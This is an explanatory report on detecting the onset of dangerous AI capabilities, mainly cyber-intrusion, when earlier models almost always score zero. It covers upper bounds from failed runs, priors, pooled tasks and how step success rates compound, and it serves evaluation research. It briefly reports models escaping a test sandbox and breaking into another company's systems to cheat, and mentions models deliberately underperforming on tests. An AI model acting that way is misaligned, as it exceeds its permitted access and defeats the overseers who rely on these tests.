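# Detecting the onset of a dangerous AI capability when earlier models almost never succeed

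## What is being detected, and why is a score of zero hard to read?

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network in every run they completed (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). An older OpenAI model had failed every attempt, and AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold out much longer (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

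In a dangerous-capability test, testers give an AI model a task that would cause serious harm in the real world, in an environment meant to contain that harm, and record whether the model succeeds. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and institutes such as AISI run their own. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes their purpose as finding out what a model can enable a particular actor, or the model itself, to accomplish. CSIS calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm, not merely when it is impressive. For example, a model that can carry out a whole network intrusion alone removes the attacker's need for a skilled team. The results matter because many developers have a scaling policy, a set of published rules linking measured capabilities to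 required safeguards or pauses.

### What happens in a run

During a test the model works as an agent. A program around the model, called the scaffold, gives it a goal, then repeatedly lets it issue a command and returns the output. A run is one attempt, which ends in success, in failure or at a set limit. The limit is usually a token budget, which is the amount of text the model may read and write in one run, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI tests with a budget of 50 million tokens per run for each of 71 short hacking exercises. The budget was 100 million for The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for multistep attacks) with 32 steps between the first foothold and full control.

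Testers score runs in two ways. All-or-nothing scoring gives a run 1 if it reaches the final goal and 0 otherwise. In the short exercises, the goal is a hidden string of text, the "flag", which a model can normally get only by breaking in. Milestone scoring counts the checkpoints a run passed. The two scores can differ widely for the same runs. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs (30%) and had completed 22 of the 32 steps on average (69%).

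When no run reaches the goal, milestones may be the only way to tell models apart. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) includes a harmless example, a robot-control task that ends in sitting down. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable both scored zero on it, though Claude Fable never found the target and Gemini 4 Argon found it in seven of eight cases. In seven of eight, Gemini 4 Argon also came within 20 centimetres of the target and tried to sit.

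### Success rates, danger levels and alarms

An all-or-nothing score estimates the end-to-end success rate, the probability that one run completes the whole task without help. The step success rate is the probability of completing one step, given that the earlier steps are done. The danger level, p\*, is the end-to-end success rate at or above which a capability counts as dangerous. Onset is the first model in a series whose true end-to-end success rate reaches p\*.

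A test counts successes but doesn't reveal the true success rate, so onset can't be observed directly. A policy therefore needs an alert level, which is the test result that triggers an alert, set so that the alert comes before the danger level is reached and leaves time to act.

Real policies use levels similar to both of these. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines a capability threshold as a predefined capability at which extra safety measures become necessary. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "critical capability levels" and slightly earlier "alert thresholds", which allow for the possibility that a model reaches a critical level before the next round of assessment. Developers tend to define their danger levels in words rather than numbers. Under one of OpenAI's criteria, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can devise and execute novel end-to-end attacks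 on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The word "can" doesn't specify how often the model must succeed, which p\* would.

How often matters because an attacker need not stop after one run. The standard measure of repeated trying is pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k runs. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

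Take a model that succeeds in one run out of twenty, so p = 0.05. Its pass@1 is 5%, its pass@10 is 40%, and its pass@50 is 92%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) contrasts pass@k with the probability of succeeding in all k runs, which is p^k. For the same model, ten successes in a row have a probability of about one in ten trillion. A firm that hands its bookkeeping to a model wants success every time, while a burglar needs it once. (The formula flatters the burglar a little, since a failed break-in can alert the owner and a failed test run alerts nobody.)

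Testers do not know p, so they estimate pass@k from N runs with C successes. The usual estimator, which *One Success Isn't Reliability* credits to Chen and colleagues (2021), is

$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

When C = 0, the fraction equals 1 and the estimate is zero for every k up to N, so pass@k adds no information beyond the fact that all N attempts failed.

### Why the score stays at zero for so long

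Scores start near zero partly because testers choose tasks that current models fail. A test that every model passes cannot rank models or show further progress. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how AISI faced this problem in May 2026, when the two newest models solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its older suite, so the suite could no longer measure the limits of their abilities. The solution is a harder test, on which scores start at or near zero almost by design. All-or-nothing scoring then keeps them there longer, because a model can improve at most of the steps and still never complete the task.

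So it is common for models to score zero on a test for a long time and then suddenly start succeeding. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. No model had solved AISI's range Cooling Tower until a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a newer saved version of the same model) did so in 3 of 10 runs. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes a case where the score has stayed at zero. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success on Irregular's easy challenges rose from 14% to 63%, and on its hard ones from 17% to 39%. Both models scored zero on the top tier, "Elite", so anyone who looked only at that tier would have seen no change.

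A score of zero is consistent with very different success rates. Suppose a tester runs a model ten times and it fails every time. The probability of this is 0.95^10, or about 60%, if the true success rate is one in twenty, and 99.999% if it is one in a million. Ten failures are unsurprising either way, and they favour the lower rate by a factor of only 1.7. But someone who can run the model a hundred times has a 99% chance of at least one success at the higher rate, and only about a one in ten thousand chance at the lower. If the danger level were a 1% success rate, a model with the higher rate would be well past onset and one with the lower rate nowhere near it, even though their test results were identical.

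### Three readings of a zero

**The model cannot do the task.** Some step requires a skill that it lacks, and more runs would only add failures. Because a model's output is partly random, its success rate is seldom exactly zero, so "cannot" here means that it succeeds too rarely to matter. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of reasoning problems, treats a success rate below a tiny bound ε as statistical impossibility and a rate above a larger bound δ as reliable solving. Between the two bounds, the model sometimes succeeds but not dependably.

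**The model can do the task but rarely does.** More runs would eventually produce a success. Whether a rare success should count depends on the purpose of the test. McFadyen and colleagues treat a task as "unlocked" only when a model solves it in at least two of five runs, which keeps lucky one-offs out of their comparison of model generations. The rule is sensible for that purpose, but it would be very insensitive as a danger signal. A model with a true success rate of one in twenty would meet it only about 2% of the time, although an attacker who ran the model fifty times would very probably get at least one success.

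**The test failed to draw the ability out.** Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training and computing budget. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test drew out and what greater effort could. *VAST* (2026), which builds hacking environments for testing agents, warns that a result of 0 out of 4 can come from opaque tasks, tight budgets or a clumsy scaffold, as well as from the small number of runs. AISI deliberately limits its older hacking suite to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over the years, and accepts that this understates what the models can do. A model may also strategically underperform on a test. For such reasons, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

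Each reading calls for a different response. More runs would expose a rare success, and a better set-up would expose a hidden one. If the model really cannot do the task, the model to watch is its successor. The data sometimes offer a hint about which reading is right. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues plotted average progress against tokens spent. The curve for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models, went flat before the budget ran out, and they think the model probably hit a capability floor. Three of the other four were still gaining at 100 million tokens, so an unfinished run by one of them may show only that the budget was too small. A poor scaffold can also flatten a curve, so a flat curve does not prove that the model lacks the capability.

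A model's success rate therefore depends on its scaffold, tools and token budget. So the "true success rate" in the definition of onset has to mean the rate under the best elicitation a serious attacker could plausibly manage, which is seldom the set-up the testers used. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, likewise states that tests can measure when a model reaches a capability threshold as long as the testers do enough elicitation. How much is enough is hard to say, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability.

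### Capability and propensity

This report is about capabilities, meaning what a model can do when someone tries to make it, rather than propensities, meaning what it tends to do unprompted. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the difference with a model that can instruct somebody in making a bioweapon but refrains from doing so.

The philosophical definition of a capability needs adjusting here, because a model can be dangerous at a success rate far too low to call reliable. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites an account by Harding and Sharadin (2024), on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model that breaks into a network in one run out of twenty lacks the capability by that standard, but it has the capability for an attacker who can run it fifty times.

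A model's propensities can still distort a measurement of its capability. A model that refuses to attack a network scores zero however skilled it is, which is one reason to test with safeguards off, as AISI did on its hardest range. Propensities can also inflate a score. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The break-in took skill and nobody had asked for it, and CSIS treats the case as an example of both capability and misalignment.

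### The late alarm and the spurious alarm

An alarm can fail by being late or spurious. It is late if it comes after onset or never comes, and spurious if a model that lacks the capability sets it off. An alarm shortly before onset does not count as spurious, because an alert level is meant to produce one then.

A late alarm mostly harms outsiders. The developer releases the model with safeguards fit for a weaker one, and the model helps attackers break into the networks of people who had no part in the decision. Defenders also lose months they could have used to prepare. A false alarm causes delay and extra security work for the developer, and customers lose access. For example, when OpenAI tightened its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, accounts it judged to be higher risk had a broader range of cybersecurity requests refused. OpenAI had grounds for that alarm, but if the model had been harmless,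 the same refusals would have hampered legitimate security work with no safety benefit.

In discussing audit thresholds, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that different parties may tolerate these errors differently. This imbalance is built into capability tests because a developer that sets its own alarm directly bears the consequences of a false alarm but shares the harm from a late one with everyone else. Governments face a similar choice, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

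Some developers already take precautions when they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI did much the same in August 2026, when it scaled up its security controls and its testing of safeguards for the coming Astra model because it could not rule out the Critical level. This approach makes late alarms rarer but increases false alarms, by an amount that depends on how hard it is to rule a capability out.

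## How many failed runs does it take to show that a capability is absent?

Testing can show that a success rate is probably below some level, but never that it is exactly zero. The lower the level, the more failed runs it takes, so a tester has to decide which success rate would be dangerous before deciding how many runs to make.

### What a rare success costs an attacker

One way to choose the danger level is to base it on an attacker's budget. If a run succeeds with probability p, an attacker who can keep trying needs an average of 1/p runs per success. If each run costs c on average, the expected cost per success is c/p. At $50 a run, a success from a model with a 1% success rate costs about $5,000.

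Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues for reporting the expected cost per success alongside the success rate. Testers can estimate it by dividing the total cost of all their runs by the number of successes. On one of Irregular's hacking challenges, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. Another challenge, which allowed ten times as many steps, had a success rate of 4.16% at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that such tasks "should be treated as practically solved" because many attackers can afford these sums. A low success rate sounds reassuring because a person who repeatedly fails an exam usually lacks the skill, but a model may have the skill and show it only occasionally. Success rates also miss changes in price. If a new model is no more skilled than its predecessor but costs a hundredth as much to run, an attack that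 used to cost $100,000 now costs $1,000, while the success rate stays the same.

Suppose that the attackers of concern would pay about $5,000 for a success and that each run costs $50. Then p\* is 1%, the success rate at which a success costs $5,000 on average. The number of runs needed can vary widely around that average. At a 1% rate, 100 runs give only a 63% chance of at least one success, and reaching a 95% chance takes 299 runs, or $14,950.

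All this assumes that an attacker loses only money when a run fails. That is roughly true of criminals who try many targets and don't mind which one they break into. It is much less true of a state-backed group attacking one well-guarded system, where, as Irregular points out, a failure can alert the defenders or close the path for good. If each failed run carries a 5% risk of detection, and detection ends the campaign, the chance of succeeding before being detected is p/(p + 0.05(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate per run. That is 17% for a model with a 1% success rate, however much money the attacker has, and 95% for a model with a 50% rate. If the system instead locks the attacker out after five failures, the 1% model has only a 5% chance.

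The attacker also has to recognise a success. A successful network break-in is obvious at once, but if only one of a hundred weapon designs from a model would work, the attacker may have to build and test them to find it, and the tests could cost far more than the runs. Where testing each attempt is this expensive, p\* can reasonably be much higher than 1%, and far fewer failed runs are enough to rule out a success rate that high.

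### How much a string of failures excludes

By the same reasoning as for pass@k, n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-p_{\text{upper}})^n=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If all n runs fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. At any higher rate, n runs would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same bound for small medical trials in which no patient has a bad reaction. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

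| Failed runs | Highest rate still open (95% confidence) | Rule of three | Cost at $50 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | $250 |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | $500 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | $1,500 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | $5,000 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | $14,950 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% | $149,750 |

AISI gave Mythos Preview ten runs on its cyber ranges. If all ten had failed, the model's true success rate could still plausibly have been one in four. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten runs, and it takes 59 runs to bring the chance of seeing no success below 5%.

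It takes 299 failed runs to exclude a 1% success rate with 95% confidence, and an attacker whose model succeeds 1% of the time needs the same 299 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. To rule out an expected cost per success of X, a tester must therefore spend about 3X on runs that all fail, or about $15,000 to rule out a $5,000 attack. Irregular asks testers to report what they spent on a task before giving up, since a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. By the rule of three, $10,000 of failed runs excludes, with 95% confidence, any expected cost per success below about $3,300. Irregular also suggests that a score of zero marks a likely limit of the model's capability, but this is too strong a conclusion when the number of runs is small. Ten failures at $50 each exclude only expected costs per success below about $190.

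The 95% confidence level is a choice. Carter and Woolson accept 90% in a pilot study because a larger trial will follow and catch mistakes. In their example, seven patients without hearing loss are enough to exclude a rate of 31%. A developer about to release a model has no larger trial coming, and a missed capability would surface only when people use the model, so the developer may want more confidence. Excluding a 1% success rate at 99% confidence takes 459 failures.

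A less demanding goal than excluding a rate altogether is to work out how far a clean result should shift belief between two specific rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) does this for tests that count harmful outputs. It takes 458 clean trials to make a 1% rate ten times less likely relative to a 0.5% rate. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean trials shift the odds by a factor of only 1.3, and one harmful output among the 520 would be stronger evidence than a clean result. Even 100,000 clean trials can't shift the odds between a rate and half that rate by a factor of two once the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that testers should stop asking for larger benchmarks in such cases and look for other kinds of evidence. A single agent run may cost $50, so testers of agents would run out of money long before 100,000 trials.

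### Error bars that vanish at zero

Many published scores come with an error bar from the normal approximation, which for an observed success rate p̂ in n runs is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

When p̂ is zero, the square root is also zero, and the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0. If we took this interval literally, we would conclude after ten failures, or even one, that the model can never succeed. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, has the same problem because resampling ten failures produces only failures.

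Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how badly such intervals perform on small tests. (CLT stands for central limit theorem, the result behind the normal approximation.) They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests for each rate at each test size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate, which a 95% interval should do 95% of the time. The normal approximation and the bootstrap both fell short, especially on the smallest tests. Even with 100 questions, the normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

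Two alternatives came close to the target at every size. One, the Wilson interval, also uses a normal approximation, but it computes the spread from each candidate rate instead of the observed one, so its width doesn't shrink to zero when there are no successes. The other was a Bayesian interval that initially treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is a two-sided version of the bound above. Its coverage never fell below the target, but it was wider than necessary. For 0 successes in 10 runs, the upper ends are 28% (Wilson), 29% (Bayesian) and 31% (Clopper–Pearson), so the choice among these three matters little in practice, as long as the tester avoids the normal interval.

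The simulations included few very low success rates. Only about one in a hundred of the true rates would have been below 1%, and the extra checks at fixed rates used 50%, 80% and 95% (the last is equivalent to 5% by symmetry). At lower rates, the recommended Bayesian interval can be too high. After ten failures it runs from 0.2% to 29%, but a model with a true rate of 0.1% fails all ten runs 99% of the time, so the interval would almost always lie above the true rate. This does not harm an alarm, which depends on the interval's upper end, but it is a reason to report a one-sided upper bound when every run has failed.

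### What the tester believed beforehand

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each success rate seemed before the test. If no run succeeds, the choice of prior can determine the answer, whereas any reasonable prior leads to much the same answer when there are plenty of successes and failures.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) demonstrates this with priors that statisticians regard as neutral. It uses beta priors, whose parameters *a* and *b* have the same effect as having already seen *a* successes and *b* failures. After ten failed runs, the uniform prior (*a* = *b* = 1) gives a 95% upper bound of 23.8% on the success rate. Another standard choice, *a* = *b* = 0.5, gives about 17%. As *a* and *b* approach zero, which some statisticians consider the most neutral choice, the bound also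 approaches zero. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) found that only two of the common neutral priors, including the uniform, agree with the rule of three.

None of these priors allows for the possibility that the model can't do the task. In 1961 the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed one that does, by giving "never" and "always" each a positive probability. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) shows that with a quarter of the probability on each extreme, the chance that an unbroken streak of n identical results will continue forever is (n + 1)/(n + 3). Ten failures then make "never" 85% probable, and a hundred make it 98% probable. Under a uniform prior, the probability of "never" stays at zero however long the streak. Because the same data can lead to such different conclusions, a tester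 who reports that a capability is probably absent should also state the probability they gave to "absent" before testing.

Winkler and colleagues instead recommend a prior based on existing knowledge. In their example, a new contrast agent for medical imaging has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk, while a prior centred on the older agent's known risk of 0.15% lowers the bound to 0.11%. Such a prior is sensible if the new agent resembles the old one. It is much harder to defend for AI models, because the test is meant to find out whether the new model still resembles the old ones. If ten earlier models scored zero and the tester builds those zeros into the prior, the eleventh will look safe almost regardless of its own results. Bowyer and colleagues prefer uniform priors so that the test results alone determine the error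 bars. That seems the better default for an alarm, provided the tester also shows how the answer changes under other priors.

Winkler and colleagues also warn that using a cautious upper bound as an estimate can mislead. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder comes out at 1.8% if the test's false-positive rate is set at the upper bound from the rule of three, and at 5.3% with their best estimate of the rate. The upper bound therefore made the alarm easier to dismiss. A tester makes the same mistake by taking the upper bound of 26% as the success rate of an older model that failed ten times. At that rate, three or more successes in ten runs would happen half the time, so a newer model that succeeded three times would not seem to have improved.

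### Is the new model better than the old one?

Three successes in ten runs after a history of zeros is a realistic case, as with Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower. Say that an older model failed all ten of its runs and a newer one succeeded in three of ten. The standard check for small numbers is Fisher's exact test, which supposes that the models are equally good and asks how surprising the split is. There are three successes among 20 runs. If they fell at random, the chance that all three would land in the newer model's ten is

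$$\binom{10}{3}\Big/\binom{20}{3}=\frac{120}{1140}\approx 0.105.$$

This result is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Four successes would have been enough (p = 0.043), but a model with a true success rate of 30% gets four or more in ten runs only 35% of the time. With ten runs per model, the test would therefore usually miss a real jump from 0% to 30%.

Bowyer and colleagues found Fisher's test too conservative on small samples and recommend a Bayesian comparison instead. With uniform priors, the same results give a 95.5% probability that the newer model has the higher success rate. A reader who sees only "not significant" will come away with a very different impression.

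Running the old model more times is a cheap remedy. If it had failed 30 times instead of ten, the one-sided Fisher p-value for three successes in ten runs of the new model would drop from 0.105 to 0.012, and with 100 failures it would drop to 0.0006. Testers can do these runs before the new model arrives, and an older model is often cheaper to run. A tester who keeps running the old model between releases can recognise a change much sooner.

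An alarm should depend on whether the new model's success rate has reached p\*, not on whether it beats the old model. Three successes in ten runs can be more than enough to show that the new model is dangerous, even if they are too few to prove that it is better than the old one. If the danger level is 1%, a model with exactly that success rate would succeed three or more times in only about one in 9,000 such tests. The exact 95% lower bound on the new model's success rate is 8.7%. Even getting at least one success in ten runs would be fairly unusual at a 1% rate, with a probability of just under 10%.

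### Runs spread over many tasks

The runs discussed so far were all attempts at the same task, but most test suites contain many tasks, so the number of runs behind a reported zero can mean different things. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero and near-zero results that developers have published. OpenAI's came from repeated runs on one task. Anthropic's counted tasks, each with up to 30 attempts. In a report on Google's Gemini, each challenge had between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on its complexity. Five failures on a challenge leave open a success rate as high as 45%, while thirty leave open 9.5%, so the upper bounds for two reported zeros can differ nearly fivefold. If a report gives 0% without the number of attempts, readers can't calculate a bound.

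Pooling runs across tasks makes it even harder to show that a capability is absent, because the average can hide a high success rate on one task. If a suite has 20 hacking tasks with five runs on each, a model that solves one task 60% of the time and the others never will typically succeed in 3 of the 100 runs. A 3% success rate suggests about one success in every 33 attempts, but on one kind of target the model succeeds more often than not. An attacker who discovers which kind can look for more of them, so the highest rate on any serious task matters more for danger than the average. If all 100 runs fail, the average success rate across the 20 tasks is probably below 3%, but the rate on any single task could still be 45%.

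Two papers from November 2026 address tests of this structure. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the luck of individual runs from real differences between tasks. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right),$$

where ρ is the success rate on a task and τ² is the variance of ρ from task to task. Extra runs shrink only the second term. If the aim is to predict performance on tasks outside the suite, no number of runs can make up for having too few tasks. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs on each, the correct standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as if each were a separate task gave 0.025, which is 2.9 times too small.

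They also compared the open model Qwen-3.8-27B before and after extra training, on about 500 business tasks. The extra training raised the average success rate in all five business areas, by 4 to 15 percentage points. But when each model had 20 attempts at a task, the share of tasks solved at least once was almost the same. Most of the gain came from more reliably solving tasks the model could already sometimes solve. The average can therefore rise without any new capability. It can also stay almost unchanged when a model gains a new capability on a single task.

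The framework has the same weakness as the normal approximation when every run on every task fails. Both terms are then zero, but Milletarì and Kundu caution that this does not prove a success rate of zero. A tester can instead apply the rule of three to tasks rather than runs. If a model solves none of 20 tasks drawn at random from a larger class, it could still be able to solve up to 14% of the class in the same number of runs per task. Real suites are seldom random samples, so that figure may be too low or too high by an unknown amount.

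In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) use a few runs per task to estimate what would happen with many more. They assume that success rates across tasks follow a mixture of beta distributions, fit the mixture to the observed counts, and calculate the estimates from it. They checked the method on 104 combinations of model and benchmark with 80 recorded runs per task, using only five of the 80 to estimate results for 60 attempts, such as the chance that all 60 would succeed. On a set of 3,600 science questions, the average error fell from 13.7 percentage points with the naive method to 1.4. On two sets of competition mathematics problems it fell by more than half, to 4.8 and 6.6 points.

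Those gains are largest with thousands of tasks, but suites of dangerous tasks are small. With 30 tasks and five runs on each, the method's 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. Tironi and colleagues also advise using the direct estimate once the number of runs reaches the number of attempts of interest. The method also needs some successes. If every task scores zero, the best-fitting mixture has all its weight at zero, and the forecast for any number of attempts is failure. The method is therefore more useful for judging how much repeated attempts would raise a low score than for deciding whether a score of zero means the capability is absent. Forecasts of pass@k also have their own difficulties.

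### Dividing a fixed budget

A tester with money for 100 runs can use them all on one task or run each of 100 tasks once. If new tasks cost nothing, spreading the runs across tasks is better. Suppose a model can solve 10% of the tasks in some class, and succeeds on 30% of its runs at those tasks. The chance of seeing no success is 5% with one run on each of 100 tasks, 18% with five runs on each of 20, and 36% with ten runs on each of ten. With 100 runs on a single task it is 90%, because the tester has most likely picked a task that the model can't do.

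New tasks are rarely free, and a realistic cyber range takes skilled people a long time to build. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) works out the trade-off for coding problems. The number of runs per problem that gives the most precise average score is about

$$0.53\sqrt{\text{cost of a new problem}\,/\,\text{cost of a run}}.$$

Running the same problem more than once becomes worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs. If building a cyber range cost as much as 2,000 runs, the formula would give 24 runs per range. Its factor of 0.53 reflects how much coding problems differ from one another compared with the random variation between runs on the same problem, so the formula is only a rough guide for hacking tasks.

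There is no safe general rule for how many tasks are enough. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed comparisons between agents using only part of each benchmark. On AppWorld, 15% of the tasks were enough to settle most comparisons correctly. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and for SWE-bench Lite even 95% was too few when the only question was which agent was better. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) improves on random choice by using the agreement between runs on the same task to divide a budget between tasks and repeats. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, this narrowed the confidence intervals by a median of 30.6% for the same 1,100 outputs.

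All three studies were designed to produce a precise average or a correct ranking, and neither is quite the right goal for detecting onset. Agreement between runs is a particularly poor guide when the success rate is near zero, since five runs of a model with a 1% success rate will all fail 95% of the time. A tester looking for onset would do better to run every available task a few times and then concentrate on those where the model came closest, using a stopping rule that accounts for how those tasks were chosen.

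Testers with a fixed budget have to choose between longer runs and more runs. Suppose a tester can afford a billion tokens, enough for a hundred runs of 10 million or ten runs of 100 million. If the success rate is 0.1% in a short run and 5% in a long one, the hundred short runs have a 10% chance of producing a success and the ten long ones have a 40% chance. If the longer runs raise the rate only to 0.5%, the short runs are more likely to produce a success, at 10% against 5%. In general, the best run length is the one with the lowest expected cost per success, which is also the length that a sensible attacker would choose. Testers who have seen no success can't calculate this length, but progress within runs gives some indication of it. If a model is still making progress when its tokens run out, as most of the newer models were on The Last Ones, longer runs are probably a better use of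 the money than more runs.

Testers can also divide their runs among the milestones of one long task, starting the model from a prepared state at each. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how much this can rule out for a task with four milestones and ten failed runs at each. If every failure sends an attacker back to the beginning, testers can be 97.5% confident that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at single milestones. If the attacker keeps all progress, the same limit holds for only ten attempts. When an attacker has many attempts, testers use their runs most efficiently by dividing them equally among the milestones in stretches of the task that would still be hard to complete, with almost none on stretches that repeated tries would nearly always get through. The guarantee holds only if the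 model does at least as well from a prepared state as it would after getting there by itself, which the milestone runs don't test.

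## Can success on single steps stand in for success on the whole task?

A model that never finishes a ten-step intrusion may still complete many of the steps, and partial successes are much easier to collect than full ones. To estimate an end-to-end success rate from them, a tester has to assume something about how the steps combine, and a plausible change in that assumption can change the estimate more than twentyfold.

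### How step rates multiply

Take a task with ten steps that a model must complete in order. Suppose that every step has the same success rate s, that the steps are independent, and that one failure ends the run. The end-to-end success rate is then

$$p=s^{10}.$$

| Step success rate | End-to-end rate | End-to-end rate with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| 0.63 | 1% | 23% |
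| 0.8 | 11% | 66% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 98% |

A model that succeeds at half of the steps in a 10-step task finishes the task about once in a thousand runs, while one that succeeds at 95% of them finishes more than half the time. If the danger level is a 1% chance of finishing, a model reaches it when it succeeds at 63% of steps and still fails more than a third. Few people who saw only the step results would think such a model was close to dangerous. On a task with 32 steps, the number in The Last Ones, a model reaches the same 1% when it succeeds at 87% of steps.

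If the success rate on every step rises by a small proportion g, the end-to-end rate of an n-step task rises by (1 + g)ⁿ − 1, or roughly n × g. A 1% relative gain per step therefore raises the end-to-end rate by 10.5% for ten steps and by 37% for 32 steps, where the approximation is less accurate. These gains are relative to the old rate, so a 10% gain would raise a rate of 0.1% only to 0.11%, which no realistic test would detect. But 23 successive gains of 10.5% would multiply the end-to-end rate by about ten.

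Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task that a model can complete with a given probability. For a 50% chance, the number of steps is

$$H=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln s}.$$

A step rate of 99% gives 69 steps, and 99.9% gives 693. On a test of single steps, a move from 99% to 99.9% looks like the last scrap of improvement on a finished benchmark, yet it makes the model able to complete tasks ten times as long. (The same arithmetic is one proposed explanation for abilities that seem to emerge suddenly in larger models.)

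### Retries and error correction

If the model can retry each step once, it fails a step only when both attempts fail, so its success rate per step rises from s to 1 − (1 − s)². A rate of 0.5 becomes 0.75, which raises the success rate over ten steps from 0.1% to 5.6%. A rate of 0.8 becomes 0.96, which raises it from 11% to 66%.

Error recovery alone can therefore cause a jump in success on the whole task. If a model with a step rate of 0.5 starts detecting its failures and retrying, it becomes 58 times as likely to finish and passes a danger level of 1%, even though its first attempt at each step is no more likely to succeed. Testing the steps separately and scoring only first attempts will not reveal this change. A better scaffold could produce the same improvement without a new model, by making the old one check its work. Retrying only helps if the model can detect that it failed and the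 failure doesn't lock it out or alert a defender.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took error correction much further. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The small model they chose for the full puzzle, GPT-4.1 mini, got roughly one move in a thousand wrong when its answers were short. At that rate, the chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ if errors aren't corrected along the way.

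Their system gave every move to a fresh call of the model, which saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and threw away answers that were overlong or badly formatted. It made all the moves correctly. In the worst case, where all the wrong votes agree with one another, a required lead of k votes raises the step rate to

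$$\frac{s^k}{s^k+(1-s)^k}.$$

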